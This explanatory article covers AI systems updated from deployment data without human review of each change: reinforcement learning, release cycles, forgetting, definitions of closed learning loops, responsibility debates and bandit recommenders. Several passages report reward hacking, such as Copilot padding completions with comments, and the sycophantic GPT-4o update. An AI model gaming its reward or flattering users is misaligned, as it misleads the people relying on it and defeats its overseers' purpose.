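# AI systems that learn from use without human review of each change

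## How a deployed AI system is normally updated

Some AI systems change automatically in response to data from their own use. For example, a website shifts visitors toward whichever version of a page gets more clicks. A company retrains a code-completion model on the suggestions that programmers accept and reject, or a software agent saves notes from one task and uses them in the next. The records used to make these changes (clicks, edits, replies, ratings, task results) are deployment data. In some systems, no person reviews individual changes before they take effect.

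Developers of most large language models, the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, train and test each model, release it under a name, and leave it unchanged until a successor is ready, often months later. Systems that learn from use without human review of each change depart from this routine but use the same parts.

### Weights, rewards and reinforcement learning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two simple processing units. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A checkpoint is one saved copy of all the weights. Developers save many checkpoints but release few of them. Because old checkpoints stay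 on disk, a company can return a live service to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback.

A model first goes through pre-training, which takes weeks or months, and acquires general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. Some of this is imitation, in which the developer supplies good answers and trains the model to produce similar ones. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but not a correct answer to copy.

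In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the model. A scoring process gives each action a number, called the reward, and training changes the model's weights to raise the average reward.

Suppose a user asks how to undo the last edit in a document, and the model is equally likely to give either of two replies. One is just the keyboard shortcut, and the other gives the shortcut after three paragraphs about word processors. The scoring process gives the short reply 0.9 and the long one 0.2. In the simplest policy, a single weight θ sets the probability of the short reply, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at zero. The average reward then increases with θ at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(0.9 − 0.2), which is 0.175 at the start. Adding 0.175 to θ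 raises the probability of the short reply from 50% to about 54%, and further steps raise it more. If both replies had earned the same reward, θ would not have changed. The update would also barely change the probability of a reply that started near zero, however good it was, because the model would rarely produce it to be scored.

Real models have billions of weights but are updated in the same basic way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings combine signals about whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's written behavior guidelines, and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects the model's behavior.

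A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and training raises the reward whether or not that purpose is served. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well in a way that defeats the purpose. *The road to better completions*, from the software-hosting company GitHub, describes a small case in the code-completion model of its coding assistant, Copilot. After reinforcement learning, an early version favored long completions and padded them with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary commentary. The company had met a related problem with acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. Focusing heavily on that rate can favor many short, easy suggestions over useful ones. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters are still in the code later.

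### The release cycle

Between the launch of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to that model. For a typical update, the company tried many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into one candidate. It ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, had experienced staff talk to the candidate, and tested safety separately. The last stage before launch was an A/B test, which compares measurements from a group of users given the new version with those from a group still using the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

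GitHub follows much the same order for the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It trains dozens of candidates a month, runs them through offline tests, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their daily work, and puts the most promising into A/B tests on a small percentage of real requests. Few are released. An April release made suggestions appear 17.9% more often, and programmers complained that there were too many. A May release made them appear 18.8% less often and raised acceptance by 23.2%. Over the summer GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates, but none was strong enough to replace the May model, and the next release came in November. Users' reactions shaped this model through engineers, who read the complaints, changed the training data and compared the results.

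The weights stay fixed after release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing model ID, the name a developer's software uses to call a Claude model. An updated version gets a new ID. Anthropic also offers short aliases for some older Claude models. These point to the latest dated version, so software that uses an alias can receive a different model without any change to its code.

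While a model is in use, the service accumulates logs, and staff use some of them to find faults or build the next training set. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights during that conversation. The feedback can affect a later version only if the developer trains on the exchange. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that AI developers usually put out a named release every few months. Cursor, the code editor discussed in the article, instead releases new versions of one model several times a day.

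### Why developers fix the weights

A test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. If the weights change afterward, the developer must either repeat the tests or trust that the change did no harm. Businesses that build on a model have a similar problem, since they have checked their products against one version of it.

If a model updated itself on every user reaction, anyone could also manipulate it by supplying reactions. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, bad actors could easily push such a model toward racist output, and ordinary users would probably make it forget its initial training after enough updates.

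That second danger is catastrophic forgetting. Training a model on new data can overwrite weights that earlier abilities depend on, and performance on the old tasks then drops sharply. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes the typical result in language models as a loss of general knowledge and reasoning after training on a narrow, specialized dataset. Researchers first saw the effect in very small networks more than 35 years ago.

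The severity of forgetting in current practice is less settled. According to Transformer, forgetting is no less inevitable in modern models than in the early ones. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) report milder forgetting. They took almost 30 combinations of model and training method, and ran each trained model and its starting checkpoint through 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after, rather than comparing average scores, which can hide a lost fact behind a gained one. They also subtracted the number of such changes that guessing would produce. On questions with two options, if both models guess at random, about a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong even though no knowledge was lost.

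With that correction, common kinds of post-training caused low to moderate forgetting overall. The losses were heavier on questions about culture and general knowledge, and many mathematics answers went from wrong to right. When a model answers wrongly after training, it may also still have the knowledge, even if that question no longer elicits it. The study compared each ordinary release with the checkpoint it started from, so it does not measure the effect of hundreds of small updates in a row.

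Researchers can reduce forgetting but have not eliminated it. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old training data in with the new. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studies cases where the old data is unavailable and the new text rarely uses many of the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. In these cases, forgetting is concentrated in the output weights for those words and fragments. Changing one setting of the training algorithm for the model's output layer removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably, on models of up to 12 billion weights.

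### Batch, online and continual

An A/B test compares versions and trains nothing. Three other terms describe how new data gets into the weights.

Developers normally update a deployed model by batch retraining, in which they gather data for a while, train on all of it together and produce a new checkpoint. Online learning updates the model as the data arrives, in the strict sense after every example. In practice the two methods overlap, so the interval between use and update is more informative than the label. For example, Cursor calls its method online reinforcement learning, but it collects a batch of user reactions for each step, so the method could equally count as very fast batch retraining.

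The goal of continual learning is to keep learning from a stream of data without losing what was learned before. A developer could pursue it with frequent batch updates or online updates. Researchers who study forgetting generally use the term for learning that changes a model's weights, but businesses often use it more loosely. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* applies it to any deployed system that turns its own experience into a lasting improvement, including one that only edits its own instructions or memory.

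### Changes around a fixed model

A deployed AI product is a system, and the model is one component of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT‑5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A company can change the system's behavior without changing any model's weights.

The quickest way to update a deployed AI system is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's messages. When an April 2025 update made GPT‑4o noticeably more flattering and agreeable, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the effect. On Monday it started restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

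Memory is also stored outside the weights. Transformer explains that when Claude appears to remember a user, the system has saved information from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model refers to as needed. Search tools similarly give new text to an unchanged model. A small filter can also change what users see while the main model stays the same. Jain reports that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot ran a separate statistical model on 11 inputs, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. A programmer's reaction to one suggestion could therefore affect whether the next one appeared.

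Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common technique that attaches a small set of new trainable weights to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. Removing the new weights restores the original model, so the change is easy to undo. LoRA is still a change to the weights, even though it looks like an addition around the model, because the outputs depend on what the new weights learned for as long as they are attached.

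Gradient Flow expects changes to memory and instructions to spread first because they are comparatively cheap, easy to inspect and reversible. A person can read a new line in a prompt and delete it, but a weight update can change several billion numbers that nobody can interpret by reading, so a team has to rely on tests to find out what the update did. A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that updates to its request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences under an unchanged model ID.

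### From a rejected suggestion to a changed model

Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor editor, predicts a programmer's next edit. Suppose it suggests renaming a variable, and the programmer ignores the suggestion and types something else. In the first step of an update, the editor logs that it showed the suggestion and that the programmer did not accept it.

The company then collects the record on its servers, along with some of its context, and the company's terms determine whether it may be used for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), for instance, announced that from April 24 the company would train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out, and that its business plans were unaffected. The data GitHub lists includes suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and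 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

The third step turns the event into a reward. In Jain's simplified scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

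The training algorithm then pools this rejection with many other reactions (Tab handles over 400 million requests a day) and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make poorly rewarded suggestions less likely in similar code. A single rejection has almost no effect. The adjusted weights form a new checkpoint.

The company then tests the new checkpoint. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor runs each new checkpoint of Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, through a set of evaluations to look for significant regressions, meaning things that the previous version did better. Finally, the company deploys the new checkpoint, and its servers begin to answer requests with it. The next programmer who reaches a similar line of code may then see no suggestion there, and whatever that programmer does goes into the log.

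## What counts as a learning loop that closes without human judgment

The Cursor Tab update is one pass through a learning loop, a cycle in which deployment data changes a system and the changed system produces the next data. Software carries out most of the steps, but people wrote that software, programmers supplied the reactions, and Cursor's staff could stop a release. "Without human judgment" therefore has to mean something narrower than "without people".

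### Six decisions in each turn

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant on a language model with fixed weights. After a chat, the assistant can save a short lesson, such as "customers asking about refunds want the deadline first", and it reads the relevant lessons before later chats. These lessons are persistent state, meaning whatever an agent keeps between tasks outside its weights. The shop has to settle six things about each lesson:

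1. What to record. The shop might keep whole chats, or only the ratings.
2. How to score it. A chat might count as a success if the customer gives it five stars, or if the customer does not write again within a week.
3. What change to compute. Here the change is the wording of a lesson. In Cursor Tab, it is an adjustment to the model's weights.
4. Whether to accept the change.
5. When the change goes live, and for which customers.
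6. Whether to undo it later.

Simple systems often merge the fourth and fifth decisions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 683 papers, gives a reason to separate them. A system may have permission to store a document or remember a preference but not to treat it as an instruction. For example, the note "this customer received a late refund" is harmless in storage but becomes risky when the assistant uses it as authority to pay the next late refund.

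### Four kinds of human involvement

A person can take part in each of these decisions in four ways. For the acceptance decision, the shop's supervisor could read every proposed lesson and approve or reject it. She could read only the exceptions, such as lessons that mention money, while software saves the rest. She could write a rule in advance, such as one that has the software save any lesson that raised the share of resolved chats in a trial with 500 customers. Or she could let every lesson take effect, watch the results and delete any lessons that cause complaints.

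The shop can mix these arrangements. A lawyer might approve each new kind of data that the shop records, while a fixed formula scores the chats and the supervisor sees only unusual lessons. It matters where people are involved as well as how much, because someone who reads every transcript but never sees the lessons has judged the data but none of the changes.

Reviewing lessons after they take effect is a weaker check than it may seem. If the supervisor reviews them on Fridays, a lesson saved on Monday affects several days of chats, and the assistant draws more lessons from those chats. Deleting the Monday lesson doesn't delete the later ones.

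In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) measured this kind of residue in a small experiment. The agent began with a written self-description that called for careful answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then ran practice chats with users who preferred speed and confidence. The agent could save memories during these chats. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, showed the decisive style. The average score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 with the careful description restored. About two-thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

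That number comes from one model family and five tasks, and it does not mean the shift was permanent. The original agent was the same model with the careful description and no memories, so deleting the memories too would have recreated it. But a rollback has to undo every change, including those that followed from the first one.

### The definition

A closed loop is a learning loop in which no person judges a particular change before it takes effect. Of the six decisions, software makes the ones to accept the change and put it live, following rules that people wrote earlier. People may still choose what to record, write the scoring formula, supply ratings or watch the results.

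A person judges a change if they look at evidence about it, can stop it, and would stop it if the evidence were bad enough. A review point is a step at which a person can examine, alter or reject a change. An automatic gate is a test that accepts or rejects changes by a fixed rule, with no person deciding.

A learning loop still counts as closing without human judgment when customers rate replies. They judge a reply they have received, without knowing what lesson the assistant will draw from it or which other customers that lesson will affect.

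With review by exception, a single system's learning loop can be closed for some changes and open for others. If an assistant proposes 200 lessons in a week and a filter sends six to a supervisor, the loop is closed for the other 194. It would be true but quite misleading to say that a person reviews changes to this assistant.

### Two published definitions

Researchers who study self-improving agents draw the boundary in other places. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, covers agents that handle images, computer screens or robot sensors as well as text. Jiang first defines an autonomous learning loop by four criteria:

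- Autonomy: once the loop is running, no human adds an annotation, a verdict, an approval or an action. Anything fixed before the first cycle may stay, including task sets, answer keys, outside judges and the training algorithm. Jiang calls these the bootstrap.
- Freshness: the agent learns in each cycle from on-policy data, meaning data that the current version produced. A version a few updates older will also do, but a fixed dataset will not.
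- Durability: the update changes the agent beyond the end of the episode, through its weights, long-term memory, tools or interface.
- Recurrence: the loop runs for more than one cycle, and each cycle starts from the agent that the last one produced.

The loop counts as self-evolving only if the agent also does at least one of three jobs itself: choosing the goals, giving the feedback or writing the update. Jiang calls this self-reference. A loop that meets the four criteria but lacks self-reference is a fixed loop.

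Jiang uses a grid of zeros and ones, Γ, with a row for each job and a column for each possible source: a human at run time, the bootstrap, the environment and the agent. Autonomy requires, among other things, that the human column contain only zeros, written Γe_H = 0. Self-reference requires at least one 1 in the agent column, or Γe_A ≠ 0. In SimpleVLA-RL, a method for training robot-control models, all three jobs belong to the bootstrap, so the loop is fixed. VisPlay trains a model on questions that the model generates about unlabeled images, and scores its answers by a vote among them. The agent column therefore has a 1 for goals and another for feedback, and VisPlay is self-evolving.

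Chen and colleagues focus on how an agent's experience becomes a lasting change. They write an agent at time *t* as A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t), its weights, memory, tools and workflows. The agent carries out a task, leaving a trace of what it did, and the trace receives feedback. A proposal mechanism uses the trace and feedback to generate candidate updates, Δ_t. A selection policy picks one, δ*_t, and "no update" is always an option. The policy uses an estimate of the update's usefulness, û_t, and an authorization condition, c_t, which is the evidence of safety and permission that the system requires before committing the update. The last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected update, and the result is A_{t+1}.

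Keeping û_t separate from c_t matters because an update can be useful without being permitted. The support assistant might end a chat with an angry customer by waiving the refund deadline. If the chat scores well, the score is evidence that the waiver worked for that customer, but it does not authorize the assistant to waive the deadline for everyone.

Chen and colleagues call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions, feedback or traces update reusable state inside its loop or runtime, and the update changes its later behavior. Their definition allows human input, and one of their examples is a personal assistant that retains a user's preferences and corrections. That assistant fails Jiang's autonomy criterion because a correction is a human judgment added while the loop runs.

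The table applies both definitions and the one used here to five systems. Two of the systems involve an agent that restarts failed servers, with a fixed test that checks whether each server is running again.

| System | Closed loop? | Jiang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant saves lessons from customers' corrections, with no review | Yes | Not autonomous | Self-evolving |
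| Same assistant, but a supervisor judges each lesson first | No | Not autonomous | Self-evolving |
| Server agent's weights change automatically according to the test results | Yes | Fixed loop | Self-evolving |
| Server agent writes and saves its own lessons from the test results | Yes | Self-evolving | Self-evolving |
| Chatbot adapts within one conversation and saves nothing | No | Not durable | Stateful, not self-evolving |

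The first two rows show why neither published definition can be used to define the closed loop. Jiang's definition excludes both versions of the support assistant and Chen and colleagues' definition includes both, although a supervisor protects customers in only one. Jiang's autonomy criterion would also exclude Cursor Tab, since programmers' acceptances and rejections are human judgments. VisPlay counts as self-evolving under Jiang's definition, but it is not a learning loop in the sense used here because its data does not come from real use.

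### Hard cases

Suppose a company retrains a model every night and automatically releases the new checkpoint if its test score is no more than half a point below the previous night's. The engineer who chose that threshold judged the rule before the checkpoints existed, so the loop is closed. Thirty drops of half a point would each be allowed and would add up to 15 points, a decline the engineer would probably have refused as a single change. Tallam calls this pattern compositional drift, in which updates that are each reasonable on their own together set a course that nobody explicitly authorized. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference version would catch the decline, but the loop would still be closed. It would also stay closed if the engineer tightened the threshold after a bad month, because that is also a judgment about the rule.

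A reviewer who approves everything is harder to classify. The loop closes without human judgment if she clicks "approve" without reading, but not if she reads each change carefully and has found nothing wrong so far. The approval log looks the same in both cases. The company could test this by adding a few changes it knows to be bad to her queue, while keeping them off the live system, and seeing whether she rejects them. The distinction doesn't matter under Jiang's autonomy criterion, because a human still added the approval even if she didn't read the change.

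A manager might release a new version whenever one metric has gone up. If company policy requires her to follow the metric, or if she would never consider anything else, an automatic gate could replace her without changing any release, so the loop closes without human judgment. If she would stop a release after an alarming report from a tester, she is judging each change, even when she decides by the metric alone. Bad judgment still counts, as when OpenAI released the flattering GPT‑4o update because its metrics looked good.

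Another company's staff might spend months writing a reward and then let new checkpoints go live without anyone examining them. This loop is closed too, because the definition concerns only whether someone examined the particular change. The staff influence the system a great deal by choosing how to score it, but whether writing the reward amounts to choosing the behavior is a separate question.

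A model that adapts only within one conversation falls outside the definition because nothing carries over. For example, a chatbot might give shorter answers at a user's request, but only until the chat ends. A learning loop requires a change that persists, such as the product saving "prefers short answers" for the next chat. No person judged that change if the product inferred the preference and saved it unasked. If the user asked for that exact note, a person did judge the change, at least as far as it affects that user.

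### Responsibility for changes that nobody judged

When a closed loop causes harm, it may be unclear whom to blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame when the machine learns in use. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. A learning machine changes its own rules during operation, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behavior. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be justly blamed.

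One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but could not have foreseen this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation rather than defects in the usual sense. In Matthias's account, the programmer hands part of the control to the operating environment, which includes the users, and nobody can predict their combined influence.

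The elevator is a closed loop. Another of his examples, a program that identifies lung cancer in microscope images, would raise the same problem even if all its learning took place before release. Unpredictable behavior and unreviewed changes are therefore separate problems, although a closed loop makes the system less predictable by changing it after its makers have tested it.

The main reply is that someone chose to deploy the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior. The manager could not foresee a particular crash but can be culpable for deploying the vehicle. Similarly, the shop cannot know which bad lesson its assistant will save, but it can expect some unreviewed lessons to be bad.

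Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he called that a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. The disagreement depends heavily on this last claim. Matthias argues that sixteen elevators serving ninety floors cannot run at their best without constant learning. If a conference fills one floor for a week, the system has to adapt to it and then change back. An engineer who approved new settings once a month would be far too slow.

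Many loops do not need that speed. The shop could hold each lesson for a day while the supervisor reads it. The human check that Matthias considers and rejects is a pathologist who confirms every diagnosis, which would defeat the purpose of a machine built for places without pathologists. Reviewing changes takes much less labor than reviewing outputs, since one change may affect thousands of outputs. A company that could reasonably have added a review point but didn't has chosen a risk it could have reduced. The reply is strong against that company, but weaker where learning must be immediate to be useful.

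It also leaves open who within the company is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that blaming developers is more controversial than blaming managers, because developers have less say in the decision to deploy. And a company that took every reasonable precaution may be blameless even though someone was hurt. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose view they discuss, accept this result. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this when the builders have made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for learning systems, and that engineers who set the standard themselves may excuse too much.

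Others deny that responsibility requires control. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that courts already hold parents responsible for some damage their children cause, and producers for harm from goods they profit from, without tracing a clear causal chain. This approach can settle who pays for a learning machine's mistakes, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. Marino and Tamburrini treat the responsibility gap as only a moral one.

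Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects to the assumption that the nature of a technology determines who can be responsible for it. People develop both machines and practices of responsibility, and she thinks talk of a responsibility gap rests on mistakes about both. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter, also denies that AI necessarily creates a gap, and its conclusion about unpredictability is nearly the opposite of Matthias's. It argues that because developers often cannot know what a system will decide, they have a heavier duty than other designers to think beforehand about what could go wrong. In a closed loop, developers have to do this when they write the reward and the automatic gate and plan for rollback, because they will not see the individual changes before users do.

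## Bandit algorithms and experiments that choose their own winner

The simplest closed loops change only which of several options a user sees. Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same article. In an A/B test, each headline goes to half the visitors until a person reads the results and picks one. A bandit algorithm instead uses the clicks so far to decide which headline the next visitor sees, so traffic shifts toward the headline that gets more clicks while the experiment is still running. The experiment can continue indefinitely without a person picking a winner.

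The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to spend money on each to learn which pays best. The news site has a similar problem, because it sees only how a visitor reacts to the headline it showed, not how they would have reacted to the other. It has to balance exploitation (showing the option that looks best) against exploration (showing other options in case they are better). Researchers measure an algorithm's losses as regret, the expected number of clicks from always showing the best option minus the expected number the algorithm gets.

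### Dividing the traffic

Suppose 100 visitors have seen each headline, and A has 10 clicks and B has 6. Three common algorithms would use these counts differently.

Epsilon-greedy shows a random headline to a fixed share of visitors, ε, and the current leader to everyone else. If ε is 10% and A is leading, A gets 95% of the traffic and B gets 5%, because half of the random picks also land on A. The site would need about 2,000 more visitors to show B another 100 times. The algorithm is easy to run, but unless ε shrinks over time, it keeps exploring at the same rate even after one headline has clearly lost.

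The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's click rate so far and shows the option with the highest total. In one simple version, the bonus is α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the site has shown the option and α sets the strength of the bonus. The table continues the example with invented click counts, where α is 1 and the algorithm chooses again after every 100 visitors.

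| Round | Headline shown | New clicks | A so far | B so far | Total for A | Total for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | 10 and 6 | 10/100 | 6/100 | 0.200 | 0.160 | A |
| 1 | A | 7 | 17/200 | 6/100 | 0.156 | 0.160 | B |
| 2 | B | 14 | 17/200 | 20/200 | 0.156 | 0.171 | B |
| 3 | B | 12 | 17/200 | 32/300 | 0.156 | 0.164 | B |
| 4 | B | 11 | 17/200 | 43/400 | 0.156 | 0.158 | B |
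| 5 | B | 10 | 17/200 | 53/500 | 0.156 | 0.151 | A |

After round 1, A still has the higher click rate, at 8.5% against 6%. An algorithm that only followed the click rate would have stayed with A. UCB switches to B because B has had half as many views and therefore has a larger bonus. B then does well, but its bonus shrinks with every round, and after round 5 UCB switches back to A.

By this point, 500 of the 700 visitors have seen B, compared with 350 in an evenly split test. The evidence for B is still weak. B's lead of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2.4 points, so someone who got these results from an A/B test should not declare a winner. The bandit can act on weak evidence because it can reverse its choice later.

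Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson published in 1933, uses probabilities instead of a bonus. Assuming every click rate was equally likely beforehand, A's true rate after the first 200 visitors is probably around 11% and B's around 7%, with a range of plausible values for each. For each new visitor, the algorithm draws one value at random from each range and shows the headline with the higher draw. At this stage, B would have the higher draw for about one visitor in six. As clicks accumulate, the ranges narrow and the algorithm explores less, without anyone changing a setting.

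### Adding information about the user

A contextual bandit learns which option suits which user. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a male teenager, who is more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans. The paper's algorithm, LinUCB, extends the method in the table. It describes the user by a list of numbers, *x*, and learns a list of weights, θ, for each article. The predicted click rate is *x*ᵀθ, the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. The bonus is α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*), where the matrix *A* summarizes the users who have already seen the article. The bonus is large when few similar users have seen the article. If LinUCB had no information about its users and described each one by the number 1, *A* would equal *n* + 1 and the bonus would be α/√(*n* + 1), almost the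 same as in the table.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged data from the most prominent panel of Yahoo's front page, not on the live page. Human editors curated the pool of articles, which changed every hour. The log, from May 2009, held about 36 million visits on which Yahoo had picked the article at random. The researchers kept only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the article that the visitor saw, which is about one visit in *K* when the pool has *K* articles. Because the original picks were random, the kept visits show how LinUCB would have performed, provided that visits do not influence one another.

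LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks per view than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that used no user information. Most of this gain came from user information, and little from better exploration. UCB without user information did no better than epsilon-greedy, but a crude method that ran a separate UCB for each of five user groups beat it by 11.6%. Exploration mattered more when data was scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the visits, UCB without user information beat epsilon-greedy by 9.7%.

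### From MSN's homepage to Personalizer

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a general system of this kind that Microsoft researchers built and used on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. Editors selected and ranked a few dozen articles at most, and the service chose which to feature for each reader. It used epsilon-greedy with ε at 33%. After each choice it waited 10 minutes for a click, because learning from clicks as soon as they arrived would have favored articles that people click quickly, such as clickbait. A new policy went live every five minutes.

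MSN first ran an ordinary A/B test of the service against the editors' ordering. Clicks per view rose by more than 25% over two weeks on one part of the page, and by 5.3% on another part with ten times the traffic. Measures of longer-term use, such as sessions per user, held steady or improved. MSN made the service the default for logged-in users in early 2016. People had therefore judged the learning system as a whole, but not the individual policies it then produced, up to 288 a day.

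This speed mattered because a policy became much less effective within days. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and left it unchanged. On the second day it got 73% as many clicks per view as a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day 46%. If a reviewer had taken two days to approve each policy, MSN would have lost more than half of the clicks that a fresh policy could get. Waiting would probably lose far fewer clicks on a site whose options stay the same for months.

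The editors could still lock an article in place, for instance during breaking news. This changed what readers saw without changing the policy, but it could damage the learning if the log recorded the editor's choice as the algorithm's. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error by overriding 10% of the choices in the training data. The policy's estimated performance in training then differed from its performance in testing by a factor of three. The Decision Service avoids the problem by logging each choice, along with its probability, when the algorithm makes it.

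The recorded probabilities also let the service estimate how a different policy would have performed. It takes the visits on which the other policy would have made the same choice, and divides each reward by the recorded probability of that choice. A click on an article that had a 5% chance of appearing therefore counts as 20 clicks. The service can test any number of policies on the same log, as long as every option had some chance of appearing, whereas an A/B test needs new traffic for each policy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using these estimates to roll back a policy automatically if its performance falls too far below the previous best. When they wrote, several customers planned to install alerts based on the estimates but had not done so.

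Microsoft sold the same kind of loop to other companies through Azure Personalizer, the Decision Service's successor. Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* explains that the customer sends the options and a reward score for each result, and sets how often the service explores and how often it retrains the model. A sample configuration from Microsoft sets the exploration rate, ε, at 20%. Microsoft's *Configure the Personalizer learning behavior* describes a trial period called apprentice mode, in which the model learns to imitate the choices that the customer's software already makes, and rewards do not affect training. Once the model would earn about 75–85% as much reward as the existing choices, a person switches it to online mode, where it learns from rewards. That person can review the loop as a whole before the switch, but later updates need no approval.

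A preview feature, Auto-Optimize, also evaluated the learning settings themselves on past data, under a statistical rule that the service managed. Microsoft cautioned that the past period might not represent the future. It stopped accepting new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023, and scheduled the service's retirement for October 1, 2026. It advised customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source version.

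### Recommendations that change every minute

A recommender for short videos or advertisements has far more options to choose from than a news page, and users' interests shift quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that ByteDance built for this problem and used in its commercial product BytePlus Recommend. The system trains a recommender on live data, so it is designed mainly for speed rather than exploration.

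Monolith's model has two kinds of weights. The first are embeddings, each a list of numbers for one user, item or other feature, and a large model has a huge number of them. The second belong to a neural network that combines the embeddings into a prediction. When a user clicks or likes something, Monolith matches the action to a record of what the user saw and trains on the result. About once a minute, it updates the servers that answer users with the embeddings that have changed. It copies the network weights, which change more slowly, once a day when traffic is lowest. As an illustration, Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, Monolith has to copy about 100 million numbers.

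Liu and colleagues ran two tests of how fast updates affect AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen item the user clicked above one the user did not. In a simulation on public advertising data, AUC was 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and about 79.4% for a model that did not keep learning. In a live A/B test on an advertising model, training on live data improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Both tests measured how well the model predicted clicks, not whether users were more satisfied.

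ByteDance saves a full copy of the training servers' weights only once a day. If a server fails, it restarts from the last copy and loses up to a day of learning. Liu and colleagues estimate that a service with 15 million daily users and 1,000 such servers would lose one day of feedback from 15,000 users every ten days. They found the effect on quality negligible.

### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

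A bandit algorithm assumes that one choice does not affect the options available for the next, as when a website picks a headline for each visitor. A ride-hailing company cannot assume this, because sending a driver to the airport changes where that driver is available next. In 2021 the American company Lyft introduced a matching algorithm that accounts for this, using reinforcement learning that updates as rides happen. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, call it the first documented ride-hailing matching algorithm that learns in real time.

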